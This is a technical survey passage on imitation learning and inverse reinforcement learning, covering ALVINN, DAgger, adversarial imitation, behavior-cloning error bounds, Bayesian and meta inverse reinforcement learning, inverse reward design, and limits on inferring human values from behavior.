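### A van that learned to steer

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes an early example, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser picture from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. The expert in this version was a computer program, which Pomerleau wrote because he thought collecting images of enough real roads would be too difficult. The program drew 1,200 artificial road images and labeled each with the turn that would bring the van back to the center of the road. After half an hour of training, the network could drive the van along a 400-meter path through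 the woods at half a meter per second. Other groups at the university had needed many months to program a system that drove about as well.

Pomerleau later trained the network on a human driver's steering instead of artificial roads (*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*). After about five minutes of training with a person driving at about 4 miles per hour, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera images didn't show how to get back there from the edge. Pomerleau, who had warned of this problem in 1989, solved it by shifting each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, and adjusting the driver's steering to match. Each image provided 15 examples, 14 of which simulated a van that was off-center.

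This worked because simple geometry determines how to steer a van back to the middle of a road. To do the same for folding laundry, a programmer would have to know what the expert would do after a shirt slipped.

### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a learner can lose when it has never seen a recovery. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Until its first disagreement, the learner passes through the same states as the expert would. The chance that it first slips at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the disagreement rate at that step. After the slip it may be in states it has never seen, and in the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1. The expected extra cost is then at most

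Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = T · Tε = εT²

because ε is the average of the εₜ. In ordinary supervised learning, a mistake on one example doesn't affect the next, and T predictions produce an average of only εT mistakes.

Suppose the hospital robot makes 100 steering decisions in a corridor, with a 1% chance of a slip at each. Its chance of finishing without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it always recovered at once, it would average one bad step per run. If it never recovered, more than a third of its steps would be bad on average. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower slip rates. With one slip per 10,000 decisions, a robot that never recovers averages about 0.5 bad steps in a run of 100 and about 2 in a run of 200.

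Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found the problem in practice when they trained a controller to copy a person's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. More demonstrations didn't reduce how often the kart fell off, because nearly all the laps looked alike. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports three or four falls per lap and rules out the usual explanations. The controller had not overfitted, since it predicted the driver's steering almost as well on new images as on its training images, and a linear controller was good enough for the track.

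Ross and colleagues trained a player to copy an expert's actions in Super Mario Bros., but it often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' solution was to let the learner make its mistakes and ask the expert what to do about them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

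1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner clones the demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy.
3. For each state the learner reached, the expert gives the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can choose some of the actions, so a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

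To see why this helps, let ε now be the rate of disagreement in the states the *learner* visits. Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the expert's actions with the learner's. This adds nothing to the total cost if the two agree on that action, and at most u if they disagree, where u is the most that one wrong action can add when the expert acts from then on. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

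If an expert needs at most five steps to bring the hospital robot back to the middle of the corridor, u is 5, and a 1% disagreement rate adds at most 5 to the cost of a 100-step run. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, as when the robot falls down a staircase, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The argument also requires a policy that fits all the collected states well, which gets harder as the states become more varied.

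After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The improvement was smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read words letter by letter and used its last guess to help with the next letter. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so errors had little opportunity to compound.

DAgger needs an expert who remains available throughout training. For Mario this was easy to provide, because the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate what would happen next. A human expert has to judge the right steering for a vehicle that someone else is controlling. Labels also can't make up for information the learner doesn't have. Bagnell describes a drone that learned to fly through dense forest almost as well as its human pilot, but sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and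 then hit it sideways while avoiding another. Its policy had no memory, so no label could teach it to keep clear of a tree it could no longer see. On-policy distillation, a later method for training language models, descends from DAgger and uses a teacher model as the expert.

### Turning resemblance into a reward

When only recordings of the expert are left, a learner can still practice if something tells it how closely its behavior resembles them. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to do this. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the learner or the expert. As the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it, the two networks compete over one quantity:

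min over π, max over D: E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

The discriminator D maximizes the objective by giving values near 1 to the learner's behavior and near 0 to the expert's. The policy π minimizes it by behaving in ways the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In each round, the learner runs some episodes, the discriminator trains on these episodes and the expert's recordings, and the policy takes a step of reinforcement learning with −log D(s, a) as its reward. If the learner does something three times as often as the expert, the best possible discriminator gives it 3/4, so the reward is 0.29. If the learner does it a third as often, the value is 1/4 and the reward is 1.39.

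The learner therefore gets a reward at every step, although nobody wrote a reward function. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, so it favors actions that lead back to familiar states, even where the demonstrations don't show those actions. Behavior cloning has no reward that would encourage this. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes the method as more sample-efficient than behavior cloning. This can only refer to the number of demonstrations, because adversarial imitation needs a lot of practice, while cloning needs none.

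The reward measures how the learner currently differs from the recordings, so differences in reward between actions disappear as the learner improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, explains that when the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every action then earns the same reward of 0.69, so that final reward can't be used to train a different robot.

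### When plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound was a standard argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can avoid any penalty for long episodes under four conditions:

- The learner minimizes the log loss, which is the objective at the start of this section with its sign reversed. The older analysis counted wrong actions instead.
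- The expert's policy is among those the learner can represent.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does.
- The total reward for an episode stays below a fixed limit R, however long the episode is.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a learner with n demonstrations then falls short of the expert's expected return by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

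with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the episode doesn't appear.

The older argument multiplied the error rate at a single step by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and such a departure can lower the total reward by at most R. The log loss suits this approach because it sums over a whole demonstration, and a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the shared parameters. Suppose that doubling the hospital robot's run to 200 decisions also halves its slip rate, to 0.5%, because each demonstration now has twice as many examples. Its chance of a clean run is still about 37%. The εT² bound still holds, but ε can fall as T grows.

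When some of the conditions fail, the penalty returns. The table shows how the bound on the learner's shortfall grows with episode length.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No growth | Linear |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | Linear | Quadratic |

Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations.

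Foster and colleagues also proved that, as long as the learner can represent the expert, no interactive method improves on these guarantees for every set of policies. An interactive expert can still help in some cases. For example, if the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a mistake there is easy to correct on the next step, a learner using DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction.

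In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not noticeably increase how far the learner fell short of the expert. The learner had the same type of network as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. In another test, which required closing a series of brackets in the right order, errors increased with the length of the series, and longer series needed a more complex policy.

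In practice, a learner can seldom represent its expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then grow with the length of the sequence, even under the log loss. A learner with unlimited computation could avoid this growth, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it. The kart's falls are compatible with the newer theory, since a linear controller given a 25-by-19-pixel image could only approximate a human driver.

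### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as joint angles, and a learner almost never reproduces them exactly. If any difference counts as a departure from the expert, the learner departs on the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the learner's error when it acts can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is much worse than quadratic growth. For example, if a deviation grows by 10% per step, one millimeter becomes almost 14 meters after 100 steps. Their result applies to some systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, with experts and learners whose actions vary smoothly with the state and involve no randomness.

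This can happen even in a stable system because the learner's corrections can amplify a disturbance. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to distinguish them. Each expert's corrections keep its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the trained policies. The theorem applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations.

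It is a worst case, though. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow with the length of the walk. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, which Pomerleau's shifted images provided. Otherwise the learner may need a more complex kind of policy. But if disturbances grow by themselves, no algorithm can avoid exponential errors from demonstrations alone. Because of these results, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) changes the data and the form of the policy instead of the learning procedure.

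Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out without using new observations. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy now does this. In 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, they found that a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people react with a delay. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well on these tasks as one that used chunks.

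In other settings, a fixed delay didn't explain the whole benefit of chunking. A chunked policy learns to predict an action from observations of many ages, so it also acts like a group of policies whose predictions complement one another. When Lazzati and colleagues ran chunked policies one action at a time with a randomly chosen delay, the policies matched the performance of chunking in both simulation and the real world.

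### Choosing what to copy

All these methods give every demonstration equal weight, even though human demonstrations contain fumbles. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a learned reward to decide which parts of a demonstration to weight more heavily. They divided their main task, folding a T-shirt, into stages such as grabbing, flattening and folding, and annotators marked where each stage began and ended in videos. They then trained a network to estimate progress through the task from 0 to 1.

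Chen and colleagues gave each stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to the average share of time it took across all demonstrations. If grabbing the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening it takes 40%, a shirt that has just become flat scores 0.5, however long that took. Elapsed time would have been a poor measure of progress, because one person may flatten a shirt in a few movements and another may need many, so the same flat shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

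For each short segment of a demonstration, they calculate the change in estimated progress,

r = φ(later observation) − φ(earlier observation)

where φ is the network's estimate. The segment gets a weight of 0 if r is negative and 1 if r is above a threshold. In between, the weight depends on how r compares with the average segment. The robot then learns by ordinary behavior cloning with these weights. It folded the shirt in 83% of attempts when the shirt started out flat and in 67% when it started out crumpled, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning.

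Unlike DrS, the stage-based method from the previous section, SARM works from video and joint positions and needs no simulator. The weights may also help with recoveries. If a person drops a sleeve and picks it up again, the drop should get no weight and the recovery should get a lot. But the robot will not learn a useful movement that temporarily makes the shirt look less finished.

### What a copied policy leaves out

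Suppose a nurse shows the hospital robot a route that passes to the left of a potted plant and takes a detour around intensive care. A learner that counts wrong actions treats driving through intensive care as no worse than passing the plant on the right. If the detour is blocked, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether to wait, find a longer way around or go through intensive care. In the lecture slides *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Josiah Hanna lists as a weakness of imitation learning that the learner doesn't understand *why* the expert took each action.

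The theorems about cloning have the same gap. Ross and Bagnell's bound can hold for every cost function with values between 0 and 1 because the learner never finds out which one the expert cares about. Not knowing the cost function does no harm as long as the learner copies the expert closely, but it leaves the learner no basis for preferring one departure from the expert's actions to another.

SARM gives the learner a preference, but that preference comes from the people who divided the task into stages. Bagnell describes an extension of DAgger in which the teacher estimates how hard it would be to recover from each possible action. These estimates distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones, but not every teacher can provide them. For teachers who can't, Bagnell recommends using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a cost function from their behavior, because cost functions carry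 over to new situations more broadly than policies do.

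## 2000–2019: inferring a utility function from behavior and prior beliefs

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner uses an expert's demonstrations to infer the reward function the expert was maximizing. For example, a robot that knew a nurse had taken a detour to avoid disturbing patients in intensive care could plan sensibly when that detour was blocked. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for machine learning, although control theorists had discussed a version of it since 1964.

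The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, uses the example of a self-driving car. Someone who writes the car's reward function by hand has to decide how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers these weights from recordings of people driving.

### Reward functions that fit the expert

Ng and Russell began with a learner that knows the expert's whole policy and the effects of every action. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the derivation. Let r be a list of unknown rewards, one for each state. Let P* be the table of probabilities for moving between states when the expert chooses the actions, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The values of the states under the expert's policy are

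v = r + γP*v, and therefore v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state, the expert's action leads to at least as much value on average as any other, so that P*v ≥ Pₐv. Substituting for v gives

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

The learner knows everything here except r, so each state and alternative action gives one linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy.

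For example, suppose a nurse can spend each minute in either the pharmacy or the ward, and always chooses the ward. The two values then differ by exactly the difference between the two rewards, and the inequalities reduce to

r(ward) ≥ r(pharmacy)

Rewards of 1 for the ward and 0 for the pharmacy fit the behavior, but so do 1,000 and 0, or −4 and −5. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

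Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that make the expert's action much better than the next best one and that are zero in most states. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the learner adds up the expert action's advantage over the next best action across all states, subtracts λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, and maximizes the result while keeping every reward between −r_max and r_max. For the nurse, the total advantage is 2 × [r(ward) − r(pharmacy)]. If λ is below 2, the solution is r_max for the ward and −r_max for the pharmacy. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the advantage and the solution is zero everywhere again. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has such a threshold, and suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest useful reward function.

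They tested the method on a grid of 16 by 16 squares where 10% of moves went in a random direction. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match, and random rewards would score about 0). The best policy for the recovered rewards matched the expert's in 94% of squares. The inequalities assume that the expert is optimal everywhere. If an animal pursues one goal and then another, its choices can conflict, and the only reward function that satisfies every inequality may be zero. Zhu and colleagues handle this by dividing the recording into stretches with separate goals, but this requires knowing where to divide it.

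A learner that only has to do as well as the expert may not need the right reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, a learner that matches the expert's average amount of each feature earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. But like behavior cloning, this method gives no guidance when the learner can't match the expert.

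Potential-based shaping makes the problem harder because it changes the rewards without changing the best policy. Demonstrations in one building may not reveal whether the expert wants only to reach the ward desk or also values each turn that leads there. A learner that stores the shaped version as a reward for turning left at junction 3 will keep turning left after the hospital moves the desk, because it has mistaken part of the value function for utility. With an exact model of how the expert's choices depend on the rewards, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant by observing the expert pursue it in sufficiently different environments.

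### Experts who make mistakes

A single wrong turn by the expert can rule out the true reward function if the learner assumes perfect behavior. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a softer assumption, which is now known as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In an environment without randomness, the probability of an episode τ is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is its return and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An episode whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers call such an expert *noisily rational*: better options are more likely, but the expert sometimes picks a worse one. The name "maximum entropy" comes from the principle of choosing the distribution that matches the expert's average behavior and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

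The learner looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. If it keeps a separate reward for each state, each update is

r(s) ← r(s) + α[expert's visits to s − predicted visits to s]

where α is the learning rate and the prediction comes from the noisily rational policy for the current rewards. If that policy would pass through intensive care in 30% of trips and the nurse never does, the reward for intensive care falls. The learner can thus learn from places the expert avoids, but it must solve a new planning problem at every update.

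A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits every expert's behavior, because it now predicts that all episodes are equally likely. This improvement depends on an assumption about how often experts make mistakes of each size.

### One detour around a vase

Many reward functions may still fit a few demonstrations reasonably well. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed that the learner should keep a probability for each one instead of choosing a single winner. By Bayes' rule,

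P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

where D is the set of demonstrations and P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gave to the reward function R beforehand. A common choice for P(D | R) multiplies together the probability of each action the expert took:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βq(s, a)) / Σ exp(βq(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, q is the value of an action under the best policy for R, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir report strong improvements over earlier heuristic methods.

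Suppose a person crossing a room can walk straight ahead, which would break a vase, or take a detour that costs 1 unit of effort. If vases don't matter, the two routes have returns of 0 and −1. If breaking a vase costs 5, the returns are −5 and −1. With β = 1, the probability of a detour is

- exp(−1) / [exp(0) + exp(−1)] = 0.27 if vases don't matter
- exp(−1) / [exp(−5) + exp(−1)] = 0.98 if they do.

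The detour is about 3.65 times (0.98/0.27) as likely if vases matter as if they don't, so seeing it multiplies the odds that they matter by that factor. The table shows how this changes the probability that vases matter, starting from three priors.

| Prior | After one detour | After two detours | After one walk straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
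| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

A prior of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Each detour multiplies the odds by 3.65, so this prior is worth about 1.7 detours (3.65^1.7 ≈ 9). It is easy to overturn, since a single walk through the vase lowers the probability to 0.18. Evidence can change any prior except one of exactly 0 or 1. The calculation assumes that each detour is a separate decision. If the person decided once and then kept to the same path out of habit, ten detours provide little more evidence than one.

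The learner can act on these probabilities by planning with the probability-weighted average of the reward functions, because a return is a sum of rewards. If vases matter with probability 0.1, the average penalty for breaking one is 0.5, and the robot walks straight ahead. After it sees one detour, the average penalty is about 1.4, which is more than the effort of going around. The robot now takes the detour too, although it still assigns a probability below one half to vases mattering.

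### Priors from a rough model of the task

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, used a rough reward function written by the designer as a prior. They had automated telephone agents in mind. Nobody knows exactly what satisfies a caller, but both sides want to finish the conversation, so a designer can give higher rewards to states closer to the end. Syed and Schapire assumed that an expert's policy π is more likely the higher its value V(π) under this rough reward. The learner chooses the policy that maximizes

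Σ K(s, a) log π(a | s) + αV(π)

where K(s, a) counts how often the expert took action a in state s. The first term is ordinary behavior cloning, and α sets how much the rough model counts. Where the expert has shown what to do, the demonstrations can outweigh the model, and elsewhere the model fills the gap.

Syed and Schapire tested this in mazes of 30 by 30 squares, with obstacles in 15% of the squares and a 30% chance that a move would go astray. The expert knew the whole maze, while the learner's rough model included the goal but none of the obstacles. The prior made the estimated policy more accurate across three orders of magnitude of α, and it still helped when the expert's policy achieved only about 80% of the best possible value. An alternative prior that favored one particular optimal policy sometimes did better with little data but hurt accuracy as the data grew. When the learner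 also had to estimate the effects of its actions, it initially did worse with Syed and Schapire's prior than without it.

This prior is over policies, so the learner copies the expert's behavior better but doesn't learn a reward function that explains it. If someone moved the obstacles, nothing in its training would lead it to avoid them in their new positions.

### Priors from related tasks

A person who has watched people fetch cups and books can guess what someone is doing who fetches a vase. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to acquire a similar ability. The network computes rewards from images. During training, it starts each task from the same parameters θ and adjusts them with a step of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a few demonstrations:

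φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

L is low when the rewards make the demonstrations probable. Xu and colleagues then check how well the adjusted parameters φ explain *other* demonstrations of the same task, and change θ to improve that result. They are looking for a starting point from which a few demonstrations are enough to infer the rewards. For simple models, taking only a few steps from θ is equivalent to using a bell-shaped prior centered on θ, but for deep networks this is only a rough approximation.

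In one set of experiments, an agent had to reach one object on a map, avoid two others and prefer dirt paths to grass. Xu and colleagues then rearranged the map to check that the agent had learned these preferences and not just the route. The learned prior gave much better results than learning from scratch when there were only a few demonstrations, but the two methods did equally well with 20 or more.

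They also used simulated houses, where the agent saw the rooms in first person and had to find a place or carry an object to another place. The table gives success rates in houses not used in training.

| Method | Carrying an object | Finding a place |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from scratch | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| The same, after ordinary training on earlier tasks | 38.3% | 89.7% |
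| Learned prior, before any demonstrations | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| Learned prior, after five demonstrations | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Ordinary training on the earlier tasks made the agent worse at carrying objects than no earlier training. It had produced one reward function that suited all the tasks on average, which is a poor starting point for a task with a different goal. The learned prior was almost useless by itself for carrying objects, but five demonstrations were enough to turn it into a good reward function.

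### The designer's stated reward as evidence

Designers usually write down some reward function, even if it is wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating it as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward function that leads to good behavior in the environments the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behavior it produces in training)

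The robot treats the stated reward as evidence about the true reward and combines it with a prior to get a distribution over true rewards. For example, suppose a designer prepares a robot for terrain with grass and dirt paths, and the robot later arrives somewhere with lava. The stated reward gives lava a weight of zero, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through. But the designer's choice would have worked equally well in training whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so it provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay the same as in the prior.

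Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had the robot draw several possible reward functions from its distribution and choose a route that did well even under the one that scored it lowest. In their simulated maps, this robot largely avoided the lava, while one that optimized the stated reward often crossed it. A robot this cautious would also avoid a harmless new floor covering, so it needs some way to find out more.

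### What people have left intact

A vase that is still standing in the middle of a busy room is evidence that people have been walking around it. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), gave a robot one look at a room that people had already been using. For each possible reward function, their method considers what noisily rational people might have done in the past and calculates how likely the room would be to end up as the robot found it:

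P(state now | R) = Σ P(τ | R)

where the sum runs over all past episodes τ that end in that state.

In the vase example, suppose the person has crossed the room ten times. The vase is intact only if all ten crossings were detours. The probability of that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.83, if vases matter and 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million, if they don't. The robot therefore learns as much from one look at the vase as from ten independent demonstrations. But it has to assume that the person has been crossing the room for a while and that walking straight ahead would have broken the vase.

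Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. A robot told only to reach a door went around a vase in its way. In another room, the robot inferred from a basket of apples that people wanted apples collected, and went on collecting them. A rule against changing the surroundings could have protected the vase, but it would not have led the robot to pick apples. The method failed in a room where the vase was away from any route people had reason to use. The vase would have been intact whether or not they cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about vases and broke it. Language models later provided a broader source of common knowledge about what people want.

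### Why behavior can't separate values from irrationality

All these calculations assume a particular link between what people want and what they do. In the vase example, the probabilities of 0.27 and 0.98 depend on the assumption that people are noisily rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) investigated whether a learner could infer this link along with people's values.

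They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly, in every possible situation, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Their first theorem says that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person could ever do. These are some of the explanations for the detour:

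- The person wants the vase intact and plans sensibly.
- The person wants nothing at all and takes each step out of habit.
- In every situation, the only thing the person wants is to take the action they actually take.
- The person wants to break the vase and is perfectly wrong about how to do it.

More observations don't help, because all four predict the same behavior in every room. The ambiguities in Ng and Russell's problem are milder. Multiplying all rewards by 2 doesn't change which behavior is best, and watching an optimal expert in enough different environments resolves the other ambiguities.

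A learner that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee good results. Under any reward function R, the learner's policy falls short of the best possible return by some amount. That shortfall and the policy's shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R, so at least one of them is at least half the gap. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for a learner whose reward signal might be corrupted, and Mindermann and Armstrong apply it to values inferred from behavior.

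Such results usually lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations. The habit explanation looks like a cheat, because it puts the person's entire behavior into the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude it. They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the person's policy. A short program can apply p to R, which gives π, and then wrap π in the planner that ignores its reward. The result is the habit explanation, so

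K(habit explanation) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

where c is the length of the few extra instructions. A similar construction gives the explanation in which people want only to do what they do. The perfectly wrong explanation is as easy to build from the sensible one. The program puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, and the two cancel out. A person's true values and their exact opposite therefore have nearly the same complexity.

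The other half of the argument is that a reasonable account of human values is not close to the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture this and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account would have to specify how strong this bias is in each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even one person's can change with the order of the questions. An account that settles all this contains information not in the policy. Under the usual form of simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so an account that needs 100 extra bits starts at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against.

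Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to languages in which c is small. But someone would have to know the reasonable account already to design the invented language, so this exception doesn't help a learner that is trying to find it.

### Adding assumptions about people

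People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree on the answer. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they say which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. On this view, inverse reinforcement learning can work if the designer supplies some of these assumptions. For example, assuming that people are noisily rational rules out a person who wants to break a vase but always goes around it.

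The assumption has to be fairly accurate, though. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) reviews several results on what happens when it isn't. A learner that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to eventually find the right policies only if people choose the best action more often than any other. With continuous actions, even a tiny error in the assumed link between rewards and behavior can lead to an enormous error in the inferred rewards. More demonstrations may then make the learner more confident of the wrong answer.

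Another proposal is to explain biases as the best use of limited thinking time. This would replace a long list of biases with one principle, but Mindermann and Armstrong object that it is extremely hard to carry out and assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. A learner might also study how the brain produces a decision, not just the decision itself. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, but the learner would still need a reason to treat one quantity in the brain as what the person wants.

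A third option is to learn the link from cases where the values are already known. In 2019, in a separate paper, Shah and colleagues trained a network to imitate how people with known rewards plan, and then searched for the reward that best explained a new person's policy. Schwarzer and colleagues do this more directly. They collect examples of behavior together with the true rewards and train one network to go from the first to the second:

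minimize E[(r̂(S, behavior) − R(S))²]

where S is a randomly chosen state, R(S) is its true reward and r̂ is the network's prediction. Nothing in this formula requires the behavior to be a good attempt at the task. They prove that with enough data and a suitable network, the predictions converge to the average reward given the behavior, which is what a learner needs in order to plan.

In one experiment, a simulated robot hand pointed toward a place on a table without touching anything, and the learner had to infer that it should carry an object there. The score was the fraction by which the robot had reduced the object's initial distance to the goal, averaged over the episode. A robot trained with the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained with the true rewards. Behavior cloning, adversarial imitation and a related form of inverse reinforcement learning all scored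 about 0, since copying a pointing gesture doesn't move an object. In a simpler task, where the robot only had to move its hand to the goal, each demonstration circled a wrong location that was consistently offset from the goal. The robot trained with the inferred rewards scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 with the true rewards, while robots trained with the other methods ended up further from the goal than they started.

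The full training set had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. Training on 80 tasks with 100 labeled states each still gave a score of 0.50 for the hand-moving task, but only 0.02 for carrying objects after similarly misleading demonstrations. The learner could also infer an exploitable reward function when the labeled states left out regions the robot might explore.

Supervised reward inference is consistent with the theorem, because the labels contain the information that behavior lacks. In these experiments, the labels were exact and programs produced all the behavior. To use the method for human values in general, someone would have to label what people really wanted in thousands of cases, including those where they acted against their own interests. The method also assumes that new people's behavior relates to their goals in the same way as in the training data.

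### Improving copied robot policies

Inferred rewards can be useful even when they represent little more than the expert's habits. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used them to improve π0.5, a large robot policy that the company Physical Intelligence had trained by behavior cloning. Their method first clones the demonstrations with a smaller policy π and then defines the reward as

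r̃(s, a) = α[log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)]

where p gives every action the same probability. Suppose there are four actions, so that p is 0.25, and α is 1. If the cloned policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that action earns log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28, and each of the others earns −2.01. Scherer and colleagues designed the small policy to return to 0.25 for every action in unfamiliar states, where the reward is therefore 0. A robot that has drifted off course earns more by finding its way back to states it knows.

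The formula comes from running noisy rationality backwards. If π is the noisily rational policy for some reward r, then

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

so r̃ is the expert's reward with potential-based shaping, and the potential is the value function V, the ideal choice for fast learning. The small policy is therefore already optimal for r̃ when practice begins. Other methods for improving cloned policies often start with a poor estimate of the values, which makes the robot forget much of what it had copied before it gets better.

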